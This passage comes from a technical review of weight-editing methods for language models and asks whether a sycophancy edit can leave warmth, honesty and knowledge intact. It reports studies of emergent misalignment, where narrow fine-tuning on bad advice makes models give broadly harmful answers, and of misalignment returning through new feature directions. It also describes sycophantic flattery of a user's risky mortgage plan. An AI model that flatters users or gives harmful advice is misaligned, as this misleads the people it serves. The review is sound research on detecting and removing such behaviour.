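Nobody has explained GPT-J's recovery. The score at 10,000 edits covers all the edits, so GPT-J would have had to regain nearly all of the first 5,000 facts while learning 5,000 others. A fault in the 5,000-edit run or its scoring seems more likely. GPT-J's F1 score on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, was higher after 5,000 edits than before editing (0.68 against 0.57, where 1 is perfect). AlphaEdit also showed no such dip on GPT-J in the BetaEdit experiments, although those used a different score and batch size.

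Both groups found that LLaMA3-8B eventually collapses, so the evidence for this is much firmer. Suresh and Hariharan saw its BoolQ score fall from 0.79 to 0.61 over 5,000 edits and to 0.15 by 6,000. They also used XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. LLaMA3-8B's score fell from 0.84 to 0.70 over 3,000 edits, returned to 0.84 at 5,000, and was 0.33 at 6,000 and every later point. A model that treats every prompt alike would score 0.33 if the prompts divide evenly and the score is an average over the two kinds, so the final value probably reflects a broken model rather than a shift in which requests it refuses. The earlier dip to 0.70 is more interesting for trait editing because the MMLU score was still about 0.60 then, but the dip reversed by itself and may be noise.

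An edited model can also be severely damaged despite high efficacy. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3.2 3B preferred the new answer 97.5 per cent of the time, but its BoolQ score had fallen from 0.58 to 0.07 and its MMLU score from 0.54 to 0.09.

The edited models also wrote incoherent text. One likely cause was the published code for generating text in batches, which may misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. The samples in the AlphaEdit paper were readable, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or a remaining fault in the code made theirs incoherent. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores can't show which was responsible, because they don't measure the text a model writes.

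### An argument that the projection is redundant

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that editors don't need this kind of protection at all. They edited several facts about one subject together, then asked about them in instructions instead of the sentences used for editing. The subject's key shifts slightly between the two forms. They argue that MEMIT's correction for old keys magnifies this shift because it multiplies by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which summarises the old keys. The inverse stretches directions that old keys rarely use, and part of the shift lies along those directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, changing the wording moved the output by an average of 26.1 units, while the edited answers could tolerate an average of only 23.3. Replacing the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced the movement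 to 17.4.

They extend the argument to AlphaEdit in two steps. First, P keeps the rarely used directions, so any part of the shift along them passes through. Second, the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal. Their average cosine similarity is 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. They conclude that a new key already lies in the null space, which would make the projection unnecessary.

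The conclusion doesn't follow from the second step, because a new key can be almost orthogonal to every old key and still lie entirely within their span. For example, if 625 old keys are orthogonal to one another and the new key has a cosine of 0.04 with each, it is entirely in their span, since 625 × 0.04² = 1. The preserved set has 100,000 keys, far more than the 625 in this example.

The averages also hide the most difficult cases. For closely related subjects such as the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16, the cosine was about 0.5, and editing one phone also changed the model's answer about the other. Liu, Si and colleagues saw this both with RoSE, their own editor, which uses the identity matrix, and with MEMIT-Merge, which uses the covariance matrix, so MEMIT's kind of protection did not help here.

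The locality scores, measured on unrelated facts, are inconclusive. Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.3 per cent before editing, 63.5 after AlphaEdit and 63.3 after RoSE. The longest sequence tested had 40 edits, too few to show the damage that builds up over thousands of edits.

The original AlphaEdit results suggest that projecting a new key does have an effect, since the result depended on the set of preserved keys, K₀. Specificity on LLaMA3-8B dropped by 12 points when Fang and colleagues built K₀ from a tenth of the usual data. A direct test would compare the projection with an identity constraint over a few thousand edits. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is also less certain than the original scores suggest. In experiments by Liu, Liu and Li, MEMIT's specificity after 300 edits was slightly higher than AlphaEdit's on all three models. On LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT scored 21.5 and AlphaEdit 19.4, compared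 with 22.3 before editing.

The complaint about generalisation is stronger, at least in theory. If a key k shifts by δ, the effect of a single AlphaEdit update changes by a fraction kᵀPδ/s. Suppose the projection leaves a component of the key that is one fifth as long as the key itself. A shift along that component then changes the edit's effect five times as much, in relative terms, as an equally long shift along k would without the projection. An edit that depends on a small part of the key is therefore more sensitive to wording.

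The measured scores don't isolate this effect. When Liu, Si and colleagues tested edited facts with instructions, AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B (63.8 per cent against 50.5) but slightly lower on Llama-3.1-8B (34.3 against 35.9). RoSE scored about 87 per cent on both models, but it also fits each edit to several phrasings.

### Protecting the loss instead of the outputs

AlphaEdit is designed to block every change in the output for a preserved key, even one that makes no difference to the model's answer. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) consider this too restrictive. Their editor lets the weights move in any direction that leaves the model's loss on a reference set of examples almost unchanged. The loss rises when the model's predictions get worse.

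For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss changes by about

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. This formula assumes that the loss is at a minimum, which is rarely true of a large language model. CrispEdit therefore subtracts the part of the change that is proportional to the shift in the model's outputs (the result is a Bregman divergence) and replaces H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian. At each step of gradient descent, it removes the high-curvature directions from the update before applying it.

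Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, every update in AlphaEdit's exact null space also lies in the null space of the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The reverse need not hold, so CrispEdit can allow updates that AlphaEdit excludes.

The full curvature matrix is too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates a layer's curvature from two smaller matrices. One measures how heavily the reference examples use each input direction, and the other measures how strongly the loss responds to each output direction. An update can act on a heavily used input direction if it moves the output in a direction that hardly affects the loss. CrispEdit therefore combines an input-side constraint with an *output-side constraint*, a limit on the direction in which an update may move the output.

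The extra room reduces specificity. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, CrispEdit's specificity was 55.2 per cent against AlphaEdit's 69.1, though its success rate was higher, at 99.8 per cent against 94.3. Ikram and colleagues report an average loss of general ability below 1 per cent, and the ICML version of *CrispEdit* extends that claim to tests of unlearning for safety. A model can evidently keep its general abilities while its answers about neighbouring facts change, presumably because those facts barely affect the reference loss.

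### Which faults affect a single trait edit

Collapse after 5,000 edits, or a projector that no longer protects the earliest ones, doesn't matter much to someone who makes a model less sycophantic with one update. But a trait edit may consist of many separate requests at the same token, and then interference can begin much sooner. Liu, Liu and Li edited facts at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of at the subject. After only 300 edits, efficacy on LLaMA3-8B was 54.7 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent at the subject token, even with the penalty on changes to earlier edits. By 2,000 edits the model no longer worked. A personality edit that uses hundreds of questionnaire items, all edited at the word "I", could run into the same problem.

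The cut-off matters from the first edit. The projection probably leaves little of a trait's keys, in which case the editor has to accept a weak edit, raise the cut-off or make a larger update. The last two both allow more leakage.

Architecture can cause problems just as early. Suresh and Hariharan observed the Gemma-2 failure after 2,000 edits, but if the normalisation step is the cause, that step would distort the first edit too. Before concluding that a trait resists editing, a researcher working on a new model should check that a simple fact edit succeeds on that model.

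Output quality matters even more for traits than for facts. If an edit changes France's capital to Marseille, the probability the model assigns to "Marseille" is a reasonable first test of whether the edit worked. But traits such as flattery and tact show only in whole replies, so testing a trait edit requires evaluating the text the model writes.

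## What has to be preserved when a trait is edited

An editor who changes one fact can sample other facts and protect them. Extending this protection to a trait edit relies on four premises:

1. A sample of keys can represent everything the edit should leave alone.
2. The sample leaves enough free directions to edit in.
3. The trait's own keys have a sizeable part in those directions.
4. If the outputs for the sample don't change, the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't change either.

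The second premise is doubtful even for facts. K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so AlphaEdit uses an approximate null space, and Liu, Liu and Li trace its leakage to that approximation. The other three premises are harder to defend when the target is a trait than when it is a fact.

Suppose we want to make a model less sycophantic. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question from a user who plans to take out a 30-year mortgage at a variable rate because a friend said that fixed rates are for suckers. When instructed to flatter, Llama-3.1-8B praised the user's judgement and research. Li and colleagues want a reply that is warm and constructive, names the strongest risk, and disagrees openly if the evidence is against the plan. For this prompt, the edit should therefore remove the flattery and keep the warmth, the honesty and the model's knowledge of mortgages.

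### Candidates for the preserved set

General text is the easiest choice for the preserved set. AlphaEdit's set comes from Wikipedia, and an editor could reuse the same keys for a trait edit. But a chat model receives a user's message between special markers, and encyclopedia articles don't contain the markers that precede a reply. They also rarely contain unwelcome advice in a kind tone. A Wikipedia sample therefore probably leaves plenty of room for a sycophancy edit but does little to protect the model's tact. Samples of test questions have a similar gap. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that estimates which weights are important from 1,000 questions in the knowledge test MMLU and penalises changes to them.

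Neutral instructions are closer to how people use a chat model. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) adapted AlphaEdit to make a model refuse harmful requests, and built K₀ from harmless prompts in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Prompts like these, in the chat format, cover the tokens where replies begin. But many ordinary instructions leave little room for tact or candour. A model can translate a sentence the same way whether or not it tends to flatter. Their edit had almost no effect on refusal. They blame the constraint, but they also edited only one feed-forward layer, so the preserved set may not be the cause.

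A more direct approach is to write prompts that bring out honesty, warmth, caution and any other traits that should survive the edit, and add their keys to K₀. Nobody has a complete list of traits, so the sampled ones have to represent the rest. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) describes a method for training a model to handle harmful requests the same way whichever trait a prompt assigns to it. For each sampled trait, the method averages the shift that the trait instruction causes in the model's activations on harmful prompts, then finds the few directions along which these shifts vary most. Training constrains the activations only within those directions. The method leaves some traits out of the estimate to test whether the constraint also works for them. An editor could likewise build K₀ from some traits and test the edited model on others.

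The preserved set may need keys from whole responses as well as prompts, because flattery and tact appear in the reply. The edited matrix processes every token the model writes, and a sample of prompts includes none of them. But responses are difficult to sample in advance, because the key at each token depends on the text before it. If the edited model opens with a warning instead of a compliment, the keys for the rest of the reply depend on text the original model never wrote. Li and colleagues get roughly the right kind of reply by instructing the original model to be kind but truthful, and an editor could collect keys from such replies. However, a candid reply about mortgages shares many words with a flattering one, so protecting the candid reply's keys could prevent the edit from changing much in the flattering reply.

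Adding other traits and whole responses to the sample improves its coverage but also marks more directions as used. An editor can always collect more keys, but the difficulty with the first premise is knowing when they cover enough. Only tests on behaviour outside the sample can show that.

### How much of a trait's key lies in the null space

For a single key k, AlphaEdit makes a share s/(s + λ) of the intended change, where s is the squared length of the part of k in the null space and λ is the coefficient of the ridge term. The table shows this share for a key with a squared length of 100. AlphaEdit uses a λ of 1, and Yang and colleagues also tested a stronger setting of 10. The other numbers are illustrations rather than measurements.

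| Part of the squared length in the null space | s | Share achieved at λ = 10 | Share achieved at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1% | 9% |

No study seems to have measured s for the keys of a trait. It may well be low, because a sycophancy edit has to act at tokens that occur in almost every conversation, whereas a fact edit acts at a name such as "France", which is rare in most text. Any good preserved set will therefore contain many keys similar to the trait's.

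*DPN-LE* (2026), a study of personality editing, gives some indirect evidence. It reports that the same neurons are associated with both personality traits and general knowledge, and that current methods change personality effectively but substantially reduce general performance. Each entry of a key is one neuron's activation, so the keys for a trait and for knowledge probably use many of the same entries. That doesn't prove that s is small, because keys that use the same entries can still be orthogonal. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so an editor could change the output for one without affecting the other.

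The single-key formula is also too pessimistic about large edits. A trait edit would use many prompts, and together they can outweigh the ridge term. In the simplest case, n prompts have the same key k and need the same change r in the output. The update is then

n · rkᵀP / (ns + λ)

and it achieves a share ns/(ns + λ) of the change. With s at 0.1 and λ at 10, a thousand such prompts raise the share from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Real prompts have different keys, so the gain would be smaller, but a low s needn't make the edit fail. It makes the edit depend on a small part of each key.

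The value of s also depends on how much the projector removes, which is apparently less than the theory implies. Yang and colleagues examined AlphaEdit's default projector on the chat version of Llama 3 8B and found it almost identical to the identity matrix, so it removes almost nothing. Only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in that model's key space had eigenvalues above the cut-off.

Yang and colleagues then switched the projector off while keeping the ridge term at the same strength, a comparison that the debate about the projection's value had lacked. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity barely changed across most of the range they tested, but raising the ridge strength λ from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved all three. They conclude that the ridge term, not the projection, is mainly responsible for preserving the model. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in specificity that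 Fang and colleagues saw with a smaller K₀, because the size of the sample should hardly matter if the projector did almost nothing.

A projector can be close to the identity matrix and still remove most of a particular key. The fifty directions it removes are about 0.3 per cent of 14,336, but they are the ones along which the preserved keys are largest. If a common token's key has 99 per cent of its squared length along those fifty, the projection leaves 1 per cent. Nearly unchanged scores for fact edits therefore don't show what the default projector would do to a sycophancy edit.

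Yang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off, so the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the removed directions holding both protected knowledge and information needed for the new facts. A trait edit would probably face a worse trade-off, because its keys should resemble the protected ones more closely than a rare subject's key does.

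### One prompt, several traits

Suppose the sample is good and the trait's keys do reach into the null space. The fourth premise can still fail on prompts that aren't in the sample. For an unlisted prompt with key q, the output changes by

r · kᵀPq / (s + λ)

Dividing this by the change for the target key gives kᵀPq/s. The ridge coefficient cancels, so making the edit weaker or stronger scales both output changes by the same factor.

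Suppose the unlisted prompt asks for comments on a poem, and the unprotected part of its key has length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the unprotected part of the target's key, k. If s, the squared length of the unprotected part of k, is 50, the poem prompt receives 14 per cent of the change that the target receives. If s is 1, it receives as much as the target. An edit that depends on a small unprotected part of the target's key can therefore have a large effect on other prompts, even while every output in the sample stays the same.

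This isn't necessarily bad, since someone who asks for comments on a poem may also get flattery. But the edit should change only one aspect of the reply, and the same is true of the mortgage question. At any token, the prompt has one key for everything the reply will express. If the editor adds this key to K₀, the flattery stays along with the warmth. If the editor leaves it out, the output moves by some multiple of r, and the projector doesn't keep warmth out of r.

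Sampling more prompts can't solve this problem, because the prompts on which sycophancy should change are largely the ones on which honesty, warmth and knowledge matter. When a user states a false belief, for example, the model can flatter the user or kindly correct the mistake. Adding more of these prompts to the preserved set blocks the intended edit, but removing them means the edit could change the other traits too.

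Refusal of harmful requests is a *conditional behaviour*, meaning developers want it on a recognisable kind of prompt and not on others. A request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a cake recipe should have fairly different keys, so the editor can put the recipe request in the preserved set and leave the bomb-making request out. Prompts can't be divided in a similar way for sycophancy.

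In AlphaEdit, P limits which prompts the edit affects, but there is no comparable limit on r, which determines which traits change on those prompts. If an editor finds r by comparing flattering replies with blunt ones, r will contain some bluntness, and the model will become colder wherever the edit takes effect. A perfect projector would still confine this coldness to prompts outside the preserved directions, which would include the mortgage question.

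### Constraining the output as well

An output-side constraint would limit r as well. Suppose w is a direction of length 1 that represents warmth in the output of W. The editor can remove the component of r along w:

r′ = r − (wᵀr)w

An update that uses r′ doesn't move the output of W along w for any prompt. If r has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with w, r′ has length 0.8, so most of the intended change remains. If the cosine is 0.95, r′ has length only 0.31. The method needs a direction for each trait worth keeping, and those directions mustn't overlap too much with the one for sycophancy.

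Sun and colleagues take a stricter approach, in which each update may move the output only along one chosen direction. *Steer2Edit* edits individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons. For each one, the update has the form

a · ugᵀ

where a is its strength, u is a direction in the output and g is a direction in the input. For an input h, the output moves along u by a · gᵀh. The input direction g therefore controls which inputs trigger the edit, and the output direction u controls what the edit does to them.

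Sun and colleagues choose u using a steering vector v, which they compute from the outputs of the component's own block. They prove that u must lie along v if no input may move the component's output in any direction orthogonal to v.

They set g to Wᵀv, where W is the component's weight matrix. The edit then acts most strongly on inputs for which the component's output already points along or against v. They also select a limited number of components, favouring those whose average output aligns most consistently with v.

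They tested the choice of g by replacing it with the average input, so that almost every input triggered the edit, and kept the rest of the method the same. When they edited LLaMA-3-8B for truthfulness, accuracy on three unrelated tests of reasoning and programming was 62.7 per cent with the selective edit and 25.3 with the general one, compared with 65.8 for the unedited model. The general edit also produced less truthful answers, scoring 50.4 per cent against 53.1. When they edited LLaMA-2-7B for refusal, the two versions had almost the same refusal rate, but accuracy was 28.0 per cent with the selective edit and 21.8 with the general one. The choice made hardly any difference on Gemma-2-2B.

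All of these updates changed the edited components' outputs only along their steering vectors, but LLaMA-3-8B still lost about 40 points of accuracy with the general edit. An output-side constraint alone can't protect a model. The theorem covers one component's output as it enters the residual stream, and later layers can turn a change in one direction into changes in others.

A normalisation step alone can make an edit to one trait change another. Suppose a vector has two entries, one for sycophancy and one for warmth, and a later layer divides the vector by its length before using it. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the layer uses (0.6, 0.8). If an edit removes the sycophancy, the vector becomes (0, 4) and the layer uses (0, 1). The warmth entry rises from 0.8 to 1 even though the edit changed only the sycophancy entry. Nonlinear functions and attention can mix the two traits further.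 For example, a neuron may respond only when sycophancy and warmth are both high, so removing either one also removes that neuron's contribution to the reply.

The guarantee also depends on what v represents. If the responses used to compute a sycophancy vector were warmer than the comparison responses, v also represents warmth. An edit that moves only along v then satisfies the theorem but changes both sycophancy and warmth.

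Yang and colleagues constrain both the input and output sides more loosely. FisherEdit penalises changes to each weight in proportion to the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. At a single token, this gradient is the product of the weight's input and the sensitivity of the loss to the weight's output. The penalty is therefore larger when the input is often active and the output matters to the model's predictions. On Llama 3 8B, replacing the projector with this penalty raised specificity for fact edits from 73.3 to 75.7 with no loss of efficacy. But a gradient computed on MMLU questions measures which weights matter for answering exam questions correctly, and a change that makes the model less tactful could have almost no effect on those answers.

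### What PersonaUnlearnBench measures

Every constraint of this kind needs a test of what the edit left intact. *LLM Persona Unlearning* introduced PersonaUnlearnBench, one of the more detailed tests for whole dispositions. Its five personas are sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. The edits it tests are meant to make a persona hard to bring out even when explicitly prompted for, which is a more ambitious aim than making a model flatter its users less by default.

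Li and colleagues pair each persona with a desirable counterpart, such as an honest and supportive one for the sycophantic persona. They wrote 200 questions per persona with the help of another language model and set aside 50 for testing. The original model answers the remaining 150 under five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to adopt the persona and one to adopt its counterpart. This usually gives 750 pairs of answers, from which they select 400 for the edit.

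The tests combine the 50 reserved questions with new wordings of the instructions. Four scores from 0 to 100 describe the result:

- *Target forgetting* is high when a model instructed to adopt the unwanted persona doesn't express it.
- *Counterpart preservation* is high when a model instructed to adopt the counterpart does express it.
- *Response quality* covers coherence, relevance and completeness.
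- *General utility* is the average score on four tests of knowledge, arithmetic, science and instruction following.

A language model acts as the judge for the first three. It scores response quality separately because a broken model can appear to have forgotten the persona. In a trial on the impolite persona, two older unlearning methods reached forgetting scores of 73.7 and 75.0, but the judge could assess only 19 and 3 of their 250 replies. Both methods scored about 1 for response quality.

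Li and colleagues propose their own method, PACE, which trains the model's weights and doesn't use a null space. It first finds a persona direction, the average difference between the model's internal states on the two kinds of response, then trains the model on prompts that request the unwanted persona. One part of the loss reduces the component along the persona direction at the last token of the prompt. The other part aligns everything orthogonal to that direction with the original model's state under the counterpart instruction. On Gemma-4-12B, the full method reached a forgetting score of 59.2 for sycophancy. The two parts alone reached 18.3 and 14.9, so suppressing the direction wasn't enough.

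This division resembles an output-side constraint, but it moves the rest of the model's state towards the counterpart instead of holding it fixed. Both parts of the loss also apply only to prompts that request the unwanted persona, so training doesn't directly preserve the model's responses to other prompts. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3.1-8B's internal states, the sycophancy edit moved the states for counterpart prompts as well as those for sycophantic ones. Such maps distort distances, so this is only weak evidence of spillover.

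The table gives the scores for the sycophantic persona before and after PACE. For the three larger models, Li and colleagues trained small added matrices instead of all the weights.

| Model | Target forgetting | Counterpart preservation | Response quality | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 → 100.0 | 71.9 → 71.1 | 70.2 → 93.0 | 68.7 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 → 79.6 | 81.0 → 81.8 | 78.5 → 95.8 | 68.7 → 68.5 |
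| Gemma-4-12B | 0.2 → 77.9 | 80.7 → 80.0 | 78.9 → 93.5 | 74.0 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.8 → 100.0 | 84.8 → 85.5 | 78.8 → 91.7 | 70.0 → 70.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 → 52.8 | 82.9 → 79.9 | 82.1 → 90.5 | 79.2 → 79.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.5 → 100.0 | 74.7 → 74.6 | 75.4 → 99.9 | 72.1 → 69.8 |

PACE strongly suppressed sycophancy in most of the models, and the counterpart score never fell by more than 3 points. But the suppression wasn't complete. When another model tried five times to bring the persona back in Llama-3.1-8B, the forgetting score for the most sycophantic replies was 75.5, compared with 99.5 on the same questions without the attack.

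For the other four personas, forgetting scores on the three smaller models were between 75.5 and 100. The side effects were sometimes larger. Removing the hallucinating persona from Gemma-4-12B lowered response quality from 80.4 to 67.7, and removing the apathetic one from Gemma-4-31B lowered general utility by 12.8 points.

The average for general utility also understates the damage from the sycophancy edits. On Gemma-4-12B, general utility fell by only 2.4 points, but the MMLU score fell by 10.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU fell by 6.1. A sycophancy edit that reduces knowledge this much hasn't preserved the model's other abilities, even if the model's replies read well.

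Part of the gain in response quality may simply reflect the absence of flattery. The judge had instructions to ignore the persona, yet it gave the flattering mortgage replies of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B only 25 out of 100. After PACE, Llama-3.1-8B responded to the mortgage question with general information and declined to recommend the loan. This reply scored 100 for forgetting and 75 for quality, although it named no risk and gave no reason.

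That reply doesn't count against the counterpart score, because Li and colleagues measure the counterpart only when the instruction requests it. The score shows that the model can still be honest and supportive when told to be. Every prompt in the main persona tests tells the model to adopt either the unwanted persona or its counterpart, so the scores don't show how the model treats a user who gives no such instruction. The counterpart score also combines honesty and support in one number, so it might not change if replies became more candid and less warm.

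Li and colleagues write that an edit must preserve the model's ability to express unrelated personas, but none of their four scores measures this. They don't report, for instance, whether a model edited to remove sycophancy has become ruder or more apathetic. The benchmark already includes prompts for testing this. Running every edited model on the questions for all five personas would give 20 measurements of spillover per model. Hunter and colleagues found spillover between traits, so some of the 20 would probably show a change.

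## Whether traits can be separated inside the model

An editor who protects warmth by removing one direction from an update assumes that this direction represents warmth and little else. Studies of traits inside language models bear on this assumption, but they support three different claims:

1. The trait is *readable*: a direction in activation space distinguishes text that shows the trait from text that doesn't.
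2. The trait is *movable*: pushing activations along that direction changes how strongly the model shows the trait.
3. The change is *contained*: pushing along that direction changes nothing else.

A constraint on trait edits requires the third claim to be true. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false, because a classifier only has to detect something that usually accompanies the trait.

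Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the first two claims on the same models in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* and got different results for each. They told the models to answer questions in a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable way, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the requested personality. Their score for readability can't meaningfully exceed 1.0986 (the natural logarithm of 3) when the three labels are equally common. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was about 1.098 or higher from layer 12 onwards, so the personality was almost perfectly readable.

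Ju and colleagues then used the classifiers to edit the model's personality as it wrote. At each token, they shifted the activations at every layer until that layer's classifier labelled them as a different personality from the one in the prompt. Turning neurotic replies into agreeable ones succeeded in only 1.7 to 3.3 per cent of cases across three models. The reverse change succeeded in 45 per cent of cases on LLaMA 2 7B Chat and 49 per cent on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Ju and colleagues attribute the difficult cases to the large distance between neurotic and agreeable activations in the middle layers, but that distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry. The test was hard because the prompt still specified the original personality. Even so, the classifiers can evidently label a model's activations agreeable at every layer while its reply is still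 neurotic.

### Removing a persona from activations

A persona's readable directions may occupy only a small part of activation space. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, gave two models 350 maths problems, each with a neutral system prompt and with one that set a persona, such as a frustrated assistant. They averaged the activations over each prompt and applied *iterative null-space projection*, which works as follows:

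1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations with the persona from those without it. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation by multiplying by I − wwᵀ/‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until its accuracy falls to chance.

The removed directions together form the persona subspace. At layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, the subspaces for six personas had between 18 and 23 dimensions, out of the 4,096 in the model's activations.

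Unlike AlphaEdit, which projects weight updates, iterative null-space projection changes the activations themselves. Its null space contains the activation directions that a linear classifier can't use to identify the persona. The method finds and removes a trait but doesn't protect anything from a later weight edit.

To test whether they could change the personas, Malik and ElSherief scaled the part of each activation in the persona subspace up or down before the model replied. On Llama 3 8B, suppressing this part lowered the score for an Indian-culture persona by 79 per cent and for an emoji-using persona by 54 per cent. An ordinary steering vector hardly affected the Indian-culture score. For a persona that refuses to answer any question, suppressing the subspace part lowered refusal by 4 per cent, which was not statistically significant, while the steering vector lowered it by 22 per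 cent.

The evidence that traits can be separated is mixed. When Malik and ElSherief weakened an instruction to avoid commas, compliance with it fell by 44 per cent. Compliance with other instructions in the same prompts changed by no more than about 8 per cent, but performance on the task varied by up to 20 per cent. After they removed a persona subspace from Llama 3 8B's activations, linear classifiers detected the persona with 49 to 55 per cent accuracy, roughly chance, but non-linear ones still reached 63 to 79 per cent. The model's later layers are also non-linear, so they could still use this information. The emoji subspace also captured more than the trait, because its later directions carried information about the content of the prompt.

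These subspaces may also represent an instruction more than a disposition. The averages include activations from the tokens of the persona instruction, so the classifiers can partly detect its wording. The test prompts contained the same kind of instruction, and suppressing the subspace may have only made the model ignore it. A sycophantic model flatters users without being told to, and its flattery may depend on other directions.

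### One subspace for several kinds of bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the source of this behavior in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning.

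Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so differences in the model's activations came from the description. Nadaf used many such pairs to extract a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by less than 0.001. The directions the four subspaces shared overlapped by only 0.18 with a subspace for writing style and 0.10 with one for topic, so the reckless persona is fairly separate from both.

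Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of broadly misaligned replies fell from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf instead added the persona subspace to the activations of the original model, up to 45.4 per cent of replies were misaligned. These results are strong evidence that the trait can be moved in both directions. But the persona subspace may account for much more of the model's activity than the random one, and Nadaf didn't run a control that matched them on this.

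The result doesn't show containment. In about 90 per cent of cases, the fine-tuned model gave the narrow bad advice it had learned, but it never did so with the subspace removed. Nadaf points out that the score for narrow bad advice comes from the same ratings as the misalignment score, so it isn't independent evidence of damage. The projection may have removed either the misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also didn't test the model's general abilities after the projection.

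The overlap between domains makes selective editing harder. Nadaf also examined three published models, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely. If we want a model to suggest bolder investments but remain cautious about drug doses, this subspace doesn't contain a separate direction for each.

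### Misalignment that returns through other directions

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence of containment, because it kept the narrow behaviour while preventing most of the broad misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few learned features. From layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, they selected 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for moving any of these features beyond its original value in the harmful direction.

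At one penalty strength, broad misalignment fell by 93 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over six domains of bad examples. Performance on the narrow task fell by only 4.1 per cent, and the share of incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found the 20 features using financial advice, but the same features worked in all six domains.

This lasted for one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To check whether later layers were responsible, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after layer 20, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they replaced layer 20's activations with the original model's for each generated token. When they repeated their search, they found new features in layer 20 that affected misalignment. Penalising both sets of features kept misalignment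 lower, which suggests that training had used alternative directions within the same layer.

Nadaf's projection removed a whole subspace instead of penalising selected features, and it still prevented misalignment after a second pass. The two experiments used different models and methods, so it's unclear whether the broader subspace or the stricter constraint explains the difference in results.

A closed-form weight edit avoids repeated passes through training data but still uses gradient descent to find the value vector. If the editor blocks one direction for warmth during this search, gradient descent could find another direction that makes the model just as cold. The editor would therefore have to check the edited model's finished replies for warmth, even if the update has no component along the protected direction.

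### Neurons shared between traits

The studies so far examine the residual stream. *DPN-LE* comes closer to AlphaEdit's constraint because it analyses keys, taken at the last token of each sample. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, it counts the neurons whose average activation differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations between samples that were high and low in a trait:

| Trait | Neurons out of 14,336 |
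|---|---|
| Openness | 5,799 |
| Neuroticism | 4,186 |
| Extraversion | 4,124 |
| Conscientiousness | 3,499 |
| Agreeableness | 3,067 |

The counts add up to 20,675, more than the number of neurons in the layer, so some neurons must distinguish more than one trait. Traits that share neurons don't necessarily share directions, since the two keys in the earlier example shared neurons and were still orthogonal. But an editor can't separate these traits just by giving each its own neurons.

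The evidence that personality and general knowledge share neurons is less direct. NPTI, an earlier method, changes the activations of about 20,000 neurons to strengthen or weaken a trait. On a test of school arithmetic, where the unedited model scored 75.4 per cent, NPTI lowered the score by an average of 16 points when strengthening traits and 41 when weakening them. DPN-LE changes only about 1,400 neurons per trait and lowered the score by 10 and 5 points respectively. But at that strength its average trait score was about 8.0 out of 10, compared with the 9.4 reported for NPTI, so a weaker effect on personality may explain part of the difference. A large change to activations could also damage arithmetic even if none of the changed neurons store knowledge.

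### Which traits survive together

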